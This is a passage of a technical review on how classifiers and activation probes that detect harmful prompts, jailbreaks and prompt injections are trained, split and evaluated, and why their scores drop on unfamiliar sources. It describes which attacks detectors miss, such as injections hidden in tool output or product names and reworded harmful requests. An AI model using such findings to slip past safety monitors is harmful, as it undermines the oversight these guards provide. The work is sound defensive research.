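One common method measures the similarity of two prompts by breaking each into overlapping word sequences, then dividing the number of sequences they share by the number that occur in either. It clusters prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and assigns each cluster entirely to the training set or the test set. With three-word sequences, "How do I make thermite at home" and "How do I make sourdough at home" share two of eight, a similarity of 0.25, so any reasonable threshold would treat them as unrelated. If the same 200-word jailbreak precedes two different ten-word requests, the similarity is about 0.91. The method therefore groups prompts that share a long template but misses those that share only a short one.

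Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether a probe for harmful prompts keeps working after the language model beneath it changes. In the second phase of the study, they kept each cluster of near-duplicate prompts within one data split. When they checked the data from both phases, they still found eight pairs of prompts in different splits that differed only in capitals or spacing, three of them between training and test. A search for exact copies had missed these pairs, which is a good reason to normalise the text first. Before fine-tuning a model on conversations, they also removed 7,598 whose opening prompt was a copy of one in their evaluation data, but other evaluation prompts appeared in later turns of the remaining conversations, so it also matters which parts of a conversation are searched.

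Decontamination starts with a finished training set and deletes test prompts that resemble anything in it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) wanted to attack models with prompts that were not in their safety training. They dropped a test prompt if more than half its tokens lay in 8-grams (runs of eight tokens) that also occurred in a single training message. They checked prompts too short to contain an 8-gram for exact matches. The two checks removed 194 of 6,532 prompts.

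If the checks had removed any prompt built from a jailbreak template, Chang and colleagues then removed every other prompt built from that template. This is sensible because a model trained on a template even once has an advantage on every request placed in it. This step eliminated 18 of 114 templates but only 46 more prompts.

The 8-gram rule also matched some short harmful prompts to harmless training messages. It would match, for instance, "Write a short tutorial on how to pick a lock" and "Write a short tutorial on how to pick a melon", which share their first nine words. Chang and colleagues call these matches mistakes, as they are in a search for copies, but kept the rule because they had fixed it in advance. Such matches would be correct for a template-disjoint split. However, the rule misses short templates like "How do I make X at home?" because they contain no eight-word run.

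Matching on templates with the entities removed closes that gap. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate websites, deleting any training example that matched a test task by its identifier, its specific instance or its template with slots in place of the details. Deleting direct matches to a fixed test set avoids the problem of long chains, because the remaining training examples can share entities and templates with one another. This method still requires a compact test set. If a researcher picked 80 test prompts at random from the 2,000 and deleted every other prompt that shared a template or an entity with any of them, only about 50 would remain for training.

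### Splitting by origin

Text matching can't link a prompt to its translation, so when a dataset grows out of a smaller set of prompts, it's better to record which original each prompt came from and split the data by original. Neuwinger and colleagues started from 2,500 harmful English prompts. For each one, they made up to 15 harmful variants in each of 44 languages, plus harmless versions. They put 2,000 originals and everything derived from them in the training data, and the other 500 in the test data. The dataset is meant for teaching language models when to refuse, but a classifier could use the same split.

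Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, did the same on a smaller scale for a filter that screens requests to image generators. Each of their 4,616 prompts exists in standard American English and five other dialects. They split the data 9:1 and kept all six versions of each prompt on the same side of the split.

Splitting by origin can still put the same entity in both the training and test sets, because different originals can share entities. The data from Neuwinger and colleagues has about 0.7 distinct entities per filled harmful slot, so roughly three in ten slots repeat an entity used elsewhere. The repeats are mostly in narrow slots such as "software vulnerability", where EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit, is a frequent choice. No entity fills more than 1% of the harmful slots in any language, so the repeats probably inflate test scores only slightly, but the split is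 not entity-disjoint.

### Writing a separate test taxonomy

A more ambitious approach is to write new test prompts under different definitions of harm. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shieldstral* for a 3-billion-parameter guard model that applies whatever policy the operator describes. They generated part of its training data from a taxonomy with 73 narrow categories and designed a second taxonomy, with 52 categories, for testing. No category in one corresponds exactly to a category in the other. For example, the training taxonomy has "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", while the test taxonomy has "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs". They also used different language models and starting texts to produce the test set.

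This tests whether the guard can apply an unfamiliar policy. It doesn't separate the entities in the training and test data, because the same entity, such as a rifle, can appear under both taxonomies. The negative examples are also harmful texts, from a neighbouring category, so the score is a poor measure of false alarms on harmless prompts.

On a validation set written by the same language models as the generated training data, the guard's F1 was 61.1% after training on public datasets and 84.4% once the generated data were added. Part of that gain could come from familiarity with how those models write. The final version, which merges several trained models, scored 88.7% on the validation set and 91.3% on the test set, which was written by different models. This suggests that familiarity with the generator was not a large advantage, unless the test set happens to be easier.

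### Filtering out prompts that words give away

Lexical adversarial filtering targets shortcuts in vocabulary, whatever entities or templates they come from. The researcher trains a word-count classifier on a random part of the data, scores the rest, and repeats this with many different random splits. The researcher then deletes the prompts that the classifier nearly always labels correctly, sometimes over several rounds. The remaining prompts are ones whose words alone don't determine the label, such as a question about killing a computer process.

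The method requires harmful and harmless prompts with similar vocabulary. In the example where the entity determines the label, a word-count classifier would label every prompt correctly, so the filter would delete the whole dataset. The filter also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts have the wrong label, and the word-count classifier predicts the true label 90% of the time. The filter keeps 98 of the 980 correctly labelled prompts and 18 of the 20 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to about 16%.

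The filtered set is also useless for comparing word-count classifiers with neural ones, because the researcher has selected prompts that word counts get wrong. Keyword rules are at a similar disadvantage because they also depend on vocabulary. A fair comparison requires reporting scores on the unfiltered test set too.

### Overlap that survives the split

A test set can share no entity, template or original prompt with the training data and still resemble it closely. In the dataset from Neuwinger and colleagues, the same language model wrote the training and test prompts, and the same judge approved them. Every variant took its label from the English original. When safety experts reviewed a sample, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. A classifier that learned these labelling errors from the training data would score well on the test set by repeating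 them.

The prompt-leakage data have a similar weakness. In the version with hidden instructions, all the harmless questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and all the attacks come from two other collections. This is true of all four test sets, so a detector could pass them all by recognising the style of a search query. To rule this out, the researcher has to hold out whole datasets.

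Most splits also leave the same harm categories in both the training and test data. If a classifier trains on 40 weapons and recipes and is tested on ten others, the test covers new entities within the same kind of harm. Its score doesn't measure how well it would handle fraud or stalking. To test performance on a new kind of harm, the researcher also has to withhold a whole category from training.

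## How much do learned classifiers lose on prompts from sources they were not trained on?

When Fomin left whole datasets out of training, the probes' AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, depending on the language model. Other studies report much larger drops on new prompts. One guard model lost 57 points of accuracy, and one injection detector's F1 fell from 1 to 0. Unfamiliar prompts explain only part of these drops.

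A score can fall on a new test set for at least four reasons, and each needs a different control:

| Reason for the drop | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompts are unfamiliar | Add prompts from the same source to the training data and test again |
| The prompts are harder | Give the same prompts to people, or to classifiers with different training |
| The test's makers define harm differently | Relabel the prompts under the policy that the classifier learned |
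| The threshold is in the wrong place | Compare AUC, or recall at equal false alarm rates |

Adding a source to the training data is an imperfect control, because the classifier then learns the source's labelling rules along with its style.

### The drop across four language models

Fomin's collection is 47% malicious. Two of the 18 datasets contain attempts to extract the same password from a chatbot, so Fomin merged them and left out each of the resulting 17 in turn. For comparison, Fomin also ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts into fifths at random and tests on each fifth in turn. Under cross-validation, every dataset appears in both training and test. These are the AUCs:

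| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap reported (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last two AUCs differ by 16.9 points. The two smaller models did worst, but size stops helping at some point. A partial run on Llama-3.3-70B gave 0.910, while logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B activations reached 0.912. A more flexible classifier didn't help either, as a small neural network reached only 0.841 on the same 8B activations.

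The lower figures pool the scores of 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives consistently higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well, so differences in scale probably explain some of the gap. But some probes also rank badly within a single dataset. The AUC was 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code that mostly contain planted instructions, compared with 0.994 on SafeGuard, a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts.

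The average also includes easy datasets, which make the gap smaller. The probe classified 99.6% of Dolly's harmless instructions correctly without having trained on any of them, so Dolly adds almost nothing to the gap. Fomin therefore also looked at the datasets that contain both labels. On the five that remain after excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the probe's accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average under leave-one-dataset-out than under cross-validation.

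### The same datasets, with and without their source in training

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on the source with one that had not. Mosscap consists of password-extraction attempts and Enron of ordinary business emails. The other four mix attacks with harmless prompts. These are accuracies in percent, at threshold 0.5:

| Dataset | Source in training | Source left out | Drop |
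|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Harder prompts can't explain most of these drops, because both columns use prompts from the same dataset, but the first column uses the official test set and the second uses the sample in Fomin's collection.

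Deepset shows why the control is needed. The probe scores 77.7% on Deepset without training on it and only 80.2% after training on it. The official test set has 116 prompts, so a difference of 2.5 points is well within the noise. The low score is therefore not evidence of a failure to generalise. Either Deepset's prompts are hard for this probe or its labels are inconsistent.

All of Enron's emails are harmless, so its drop is a rise in the false alarm rate, from 0.8% to 17.4%. The likely reason is that two other datasets, BIPIA and LLMail, contain emails with planted instructions, and at least 95% of the prompts in each are attacks. Without Enron, the training data has few harmless emails, so the probe may learn that an email is usually an attack.

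A better threshold would help on some datasets but not others. The best threshold was 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset and 0.73 for Jayavibhav. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on Deepset, but by less than 1 on Jayavibhav. The threshold therefore doesn't explain the 25-point drop on Jayavibhav. Jayavibhav's makers may have counted some prompts as attacks that the other datasets' makers would not, which could explain the drop. Someone could test this by relabeling a sample of Jayavibhav under the other datasets' rules and checking whether the probe's errors disappear.

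An operator can't choose a separate threshold for each source. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for injections and jailbreaks, picks one threshold on held-out data, allowing at most 1% false alarms, and applies it to all 16 of its benchmarks. It also checks whether the threshold transfers. The results of such a test include errors caused by a misplaced threshold, as results in real use would.

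### AdvBench and HarmBench

When Fomin left HarmBench out of the training data, the Llama-3.1-8B probe's recall on it was only 42.8% at threshold 0.5. Recall on AdvBench was 90.8% when that dataset was left out instead. Both datasets contain direct harmful requests, so the 48-point difference needs an explanation.

Part of the loss could come from differences in how datasets define harm. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *ExpGuard* that HarmBench includes a category of copyright requests, and a probe trained on requests about weapons and hacking is unlikely to flag a request for song lyrics. Recall by category would show whether this explains part of the loss.

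Part of the loss also comes from the probe's design. When Fomin read the activations at the final token of the whole input, a few positions after the end of the user's message, recall on HarmBench rose to 65.0% with the same prompts and labels. But the same change cut recall on LLMail from 71% to 29%. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama barely helped, with recall on HarmBench between 45% and 52%.

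A classifier can recognise these requests. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the 920 requests in the two sets, missing about 24. Even if all 24 were in HarmBench, it caught 94% of HarmBench. The probe's threshold doesn't fully explain its lower recall, because the probe caught 63.9% of the 920 when Fomin set its threshold to match Llama Guard's false alarm rate of 3.0%. Llama Guard was trained on direct requests, some of which may have been very similar to these.

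Leaving out one dataset still leaves the other in the training data, and Fomin found that the two lie close together in the model's activations. When Fomin left out both, recall on the 920 requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. So a probe trained only on jailbreaks, injections and the like misses more than half of the direct harmful requests at the default threshold. For jailbreaks, the drop was only 1 point larger when the whole category was left out than when one dataset was left out at a time.

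### Can the probe tell which dataset a prompt came from?

A probe can use a dataset's style as a shortcut only if the activations contain information about that style. To test whether they do, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. Its input came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a vector of activations into a long list of features, each of which ideally represents a recognisable concept. The list had 131,072 features, of which about 47 were nonzero at a time.

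The classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18. With raw activations as input, its accuracy was 89.1%. Eleven of the 17 merged datasets contain only one label, so recognising one of them is enough to label every prompt in it correctly. A probe could therefore improve its cross-validation score by recognising datasets, but this doesn't prove that it does so.

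Fomin then looked for features that depend on a particular dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature for email headers has a weight of −2 in the full probe, because Enron is full of harmless emails, and −0.1 when the probe is trained without Enron. Its retention is at most 0.05. If a feature for role-play has a weight of 3 in the full probe and its weight never falls below 2.7, its retention is 0.9.

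Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (14 features), and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were also much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so anyone who checked only that difference would have taken them for good signs of an attack.

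A feature with low retention can still be a good reason to flag a prompt. For example, if only one dataset contains requests about poisons, a feature for poisons will lose most of its weight when that dataset is removed.

To test whether the shortcuts cause the gap, Fomin removed the 14 features and retrained the classifier. The AUC, averaged over the datasets with both labels, went from 0.867 to 0.866. It rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Other features evidently carry much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The shortcuts are still useful for explaining individual verdicts. When Fomin weighted each feature's contribution by its retention, the list of the 20 most influential features changed for 98% of prompts.

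### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Researchers in other fields have methods for making a classifier ignore where its data came from. Fomin tried seven fixes, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one on Gemma-3-27B, and measured the change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out score:

| Fix | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against an opponent that tries to guess the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
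| Weight prompts by one over the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods comes close to recovering 8 points. Fomin didn't try every setting, and the first method's results were unstable from run to run, so a better version might exist.

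Deleting the 16 dataset directions did not reliably help: the effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of tools. Deleting 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points, so the dataset directions must also carry information about harm. Fomin concludes that the signals for dataset and for harm partly overlap.

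In this data, the signals for harm and for dataset source inevitably overlap to some extent, because AdvBench is entirely harmful and Dolly is entirely harmless. Even a perfect measure of harm would help tell the datasets apart, so removing everything that separates them would remove part of that measure. The two signals would be much easier to separate if each dataset contained harmful and harmless prompts in similar proportions.

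### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar surroundings

A prompt can be unfamiliar because its request is new or because the text around the request is new. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) separated these two cases in a test of 15 prompt-injection detectors.

One of them, PIGuard, has public training data that include 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. Liu set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on each benchmark. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the BIPIA injections whose attack text was not in its training data, but only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tools. A misplaced threshold therefore can't explain the gap. The AgentDojo injections can be detected, since another detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of them. Its developers had trained it on similar tool output, and Liu searched the relevant training sets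 and found no attack text from any of the benchmarks.

PIGuard's training data also include 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. Liu hid all 62 in product names in a simulated shop's database. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine instructions are too few to measure a small difference, but training on the attack text gave no large advantage. The surrounding text affected this detector far more than the attack itself. A guard model might likewise recognise a harmful request on its own but miss it in the middle of a long document.

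### Qwen3Guard's drop from 91% to 34%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

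Accuracy is a poor measure here because the two sets have different mixtures. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much lower on the new prompts even if it treats both sets the same way. Young doesn't list recall separately for the two sets, but it can be worked out approximately from the overall figures. The ranges for the new prompts depend on how many of the ten harmless ones the guard got right:

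| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Recall, public (%) | Recall, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | about 90 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | about 84 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | about 82 | 43–50 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | about 22 | 19–27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | about 50 | 46–53 |

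Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of the public harmful prompts but a third of the new ones. This loss is real, since the margin of error with 145 new prompts is about 8 points, far too small to explain it. Llama Guard 3 caught roughly the same share of both sets, so nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the different mixture of prompts.

Granite Guardian 3.2 also has about the same recall on both sets, but only because it already missed half of the harmful prompts in the public datasets, so Young's description of it as the best generaliser is generous. Part of the problem may be its output format. It correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and, according to Young, let through only 12.5%, so it seems to have given no readable verdict on more than a third of them.

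Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained on the public benchmarks, but accepts that the gap doesn't prove it. The new prompts are also harder by design, since their intent is less obvious than in most public ones. Each of the five guards in the table caught between about a fifth and a half of the new prompts, as one would expect if the prompts were hard for all of them.

The definition of harm is another problem. One published example of an adversarial prompt is a customer asking for a late refund after a death in the family. Another, listed as a boundary case, asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. A guard that follows an ordinary safety policy should let both through. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the guards' developers might not agree with them. Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "Controversial",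 would suit many such prompts, so its score depends on how the scoring software counts that verdict.

A researcher could separate unfamiliarity from difficulty by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones and rewriting public requests to be as indirect as Young's. If Qwen3Guard caught the blunt new prompts but missed the indirect rewrites, difficulty would explain the drop. If it missed both, memorisation would be much more plausible.

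### A detector that went from 1.000 to 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report the most extreme drop. The second version of ProtectAI's detector got an F1 of 1.000 on their own set of 50 harmless prompts, injections and jailbreaks, all written by a language model, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector had memorised public data that overlap with their 50 prompts and could not generalise to attacks published after its release.

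A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI built the detector for prompt injection, and JailbreakBench's 200 prompts, despite the name, are plain requests with no injection in them. A detector that looks for attempts to override instructions should ignore a blunt request for a phishing email. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a different dataset for attacks on a system's instructions.

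If memorisation were the problem, the detector should catch older harmful requests and miss newer ones. If the detector was built for another task, it should miss plain harmful requests of any age but catch at least some disguised ones. Fomin's results fit the second explanation. The detector missed all the direct requests, including those from AdvBench, which dates from 2023, the year before the detector came out. But it caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks and all of the password-extraction attempts.

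The classifier also did poorly at detecting injections. It missed most of the planted injections in Fomin's collection, and in Liu's test it caught only 0.5% of those in AgentDojo at a 1% false-alarm rate. It may well generalise badly within its own task, but its zero on JailbreakBench is not evidence of that.

The F1 of zero is partly an artefact, because Neves and colleagues report the highest F1 over a range of thresholds that can't have gone low enough. Half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag every prompt would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The AUC was 0.600, so the detector ranks harmful requests slightly above harmless ones, but it gives nearly all of them very low scores.

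GuardNet, the detector that Neves and colleagues built themselves, had an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 prompts but 0.71 on JailbreakBench, barely above the 0.667 for flagging everything. They had chosen the threshold for the 0.92 result on those same 50 prompts, and at the default threshold the F1 was 0.77. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell, from 0.947 to 0.747, so much of the loss came from worse ranking of the prompts and not just from the threshold. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench with 8% false alarms, so they aren't especially hard to detect. GuardNet was trained mostly on injections and jailbreaks, so it too had probably seen few examples of this task.

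### Technical vocabulary in finance, medicine and law

A classifier could miss a harmful request that uses technical terms absent from its training data. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, and someone who asks how to conceal one may be planning fraud. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 such terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three other language models labelled the prompts. The resulting test set, ExpGuardTest, has 2,275 items. Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, on the training set, which also includes general prompts from public sources.

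These are F1 scores for labelling prompts, in percent. The public figure is an average over six benchmarks:

| Classifier | Public benchmarks | ExpGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 36.7 | 0.5 |

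Technical vocabulary doesn't seem to be a general problem for guard models. WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 each score about the same on specialist and non-specialist prompts, and NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard scores higher on the specialist ones. Small differences in F1 mean little because the share of harmful prompts differs between test sets.

The OpenAI Moderation API's performance most likely dropped so sharply because of how it defines harm. Its categories cover things like hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so a request for help with tax evasion falls outside all of them, however plainly the user words it. ShieldGemma may have a similar problem, since its F1 was 2.4% on finance but 38.5% on medicine.

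Choi and colleagues also tested the effect of unfamiliarity by training a second version of ExpGuard without the specialist prompts. F1 on ExpGuardTest fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, while the average on the public benchmarks hardly moved (85.7% to 85.1%). Both versions were tested on the same items, so difficulty can't account for the 8-point drop.

But some of those 8 points may come from ExpGuard having learned how GPT-4o phrases such requests, as well as the vocabulary, because the specialist training and test prompts came from the same process. GPT-4o also wrote the harmful and harmless prompts under different instructions, so differences in style may give away the label. A version of ExpGuard with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.6% on the specialist test, higher than every other developer's guard, but 77.9% on the public benchmarks. This suggests that familiarity with the data matters more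 on the specialist test than the model's ability.

ExpGuard also learned the labelling rules, and some of the labels are debatable. Choi and colleagues give an example of a harmful prompt about how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome at different bookmakers. They concede in their explanation that this isn't always illegal. Bank employees reviewed the finance labels in the test set and agreed closely with the language models (a kappa of 0.89), but no specialists reviewed the medical or legal ones.

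The training and test prompts probably share terms as well. There are 22,182 specialist prompts across the two sets, or about eight per term, and a tenth of them are in the test set. If they were split at random, almost every term in the test set would also occur in training. Splitting them by term would measure how well ExpGuard classifies prompts with terms that were not in its training data. Training on finance and medicine and testing on law would be stricter still, though both sets would share GPT-4o's style unless people or another model wrote the test prompts.

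## Do classifiers detect harm, or the words and phrasing that go with it?

A classifier that fails on new sources may have learned to recognize the words and sentence patterns of its harmful training prompts instead of harm itself. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes do this.

### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier for each of seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Its input was the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. When the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

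They then trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested on three datasets that were not in the training data. Every prompt flagged in HarmBench or AdvBench is a correct catch, and every prompt flagged in Dolly is a false alarm. These are the shares of prompts flagged, in percent, for three of the models:

| Language model and harmful training set | Accuracy, familiar sources | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
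|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

In the ForbiddenQuestions rows, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful requests for six of the seven language models. A probe that ranked harmful prompts higher would flag them more often at any threshold, so a misplaced threshold can't explain this. Grammar is a likely explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca is full of commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could separate the two by treating questions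 as harmful and commands as harmless, but most requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are also commands.

Training on only two datasets also contributed to the collapse. Fomin's probe, which was trained on many more sources, caught most AdvBench prompts even when AdvBench was left out of its training data.

Using a different layer or a base model without chat training made little difference. Even the first layer, which combines little information across the words of a prompt, gave 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar sources.

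That suggests individual words are nearly enough, and Wang and colleagues checked this by training a naive Bayes classifier on the same pairs of datasets, using counts of single words or short word sequences. Accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was above 0.95 for most pairs. A probe's 99% on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm, because a classifier that only counts words can also score highly. The result doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words, since two classifiers can get the same score in different ways.

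### Same frame, harmless content

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts plus Alpaca or Dolly, and tested them on the innocent versions.

Accuracy was at least 98.6% on the original data but only 8% to 37% on the swapped prompts. The swapped prompts are harmless, so accuracy here is the share that the probes correctly let through. The probes therefore wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them. (One caption in the paper describes these results as high accuracy, which contradicts the figures.)

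A keyword filter would presumably have let most of these prompts through, because the alarming words were gone. The probes seem to have recognised the frames instead. To check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the swapped prompts without changing their new, harmless meaning. These are the shares let through, in percent, by probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set:

| Language model | AdvBench, swapped | AdvBench, swapped and reworded | HarmBench, swapped | HarmBench, swapped and reworded |
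|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.4 | 82.7 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.0 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4 | 99.8 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The recovery is strong evidence that phrasing affects these probes' output. The effect of content is less clear, because the comparison doesn't include reworded prompts that are still harmful. If the probes also classified those as harmless, content would have almost no effect. The rewording may also have made the prompts more like Alpaca, since an OpenAI model wrote both.

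The swaps have problems too. Wang and colleagues appear to have swapped words in whole datasets, not just in the held-out fifth, so most swapped prompts probably share a frame with a prompt in the training data. This is the same template overlap as before, but here it produces errors instead of inflating the score. They also asked GPT-4o for words that sound like the originals, and one of their examples changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some swapped prompts are probably close to nonsense, which real users rarely send.

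In the last experiment, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, so they respond to alarming words as well as to frames.

The language models themselves did far better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because alarming words alone can separate much of AdvBench from Alpaca. Asking the models about the swapped prompts would have been a better test. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, raised a probe's AUC on unseen sources by up to about 4 points by adding an instruction to classify the prompt, though they don't claim that the probe then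 detects harm.

### What the harmless examples leave out

Much of this follows from the choice of harmless training data. Alpaca and Dolly contain few questions about killing Python processes and few harmless prompts phrased like those in AdvBench. A probe that treats words like "kill" or AdvBench-style phrasing as harmful therefore makes almost no errors in training.

Naive Bayes weights each word by the ratio of its frequency in harmful prompts to its frequency in harmless ones. Suppose "explosive" is 50 times as common in the harmful training prompts as in Alpaca, because everyday instructions rarely mention explosives. Among the users of a real service, who may include mining engineers and chemistry students, it might be only 5 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, a request containing the word has a 34% chance of being harmful at a ratio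 of 50, but a 5% chance at a ratio of 5. The harmful prompts could be identical in both cases, with the difference coming entirely from the harmless ones.

Research on prompt attacks has reached the same conclusion. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that if the attacks in the training data share a surface feature, such as their position in the prompt or a particular string, a model can do well in training by relying on that feature instead of malicious intent. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) attributes the shortcuts its probes learned to the fact that the harmless examples never had the same formatting as the attacks.

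If the harmless data are the problem, probes should do better when alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe training prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, and tested each probe only on groups absent from its training data. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four language models. The best text-only classifier, a logistic regression on sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. On this test, at least, the probes detect something that the text-only classifiers miss.

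The advantage was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so testing only on everyday prompts would not have revealed the problem. Some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, since OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process. The training set also had only 450 prompts. Still, adding harmless prompts with alarming words seems to solve only part of the problem.

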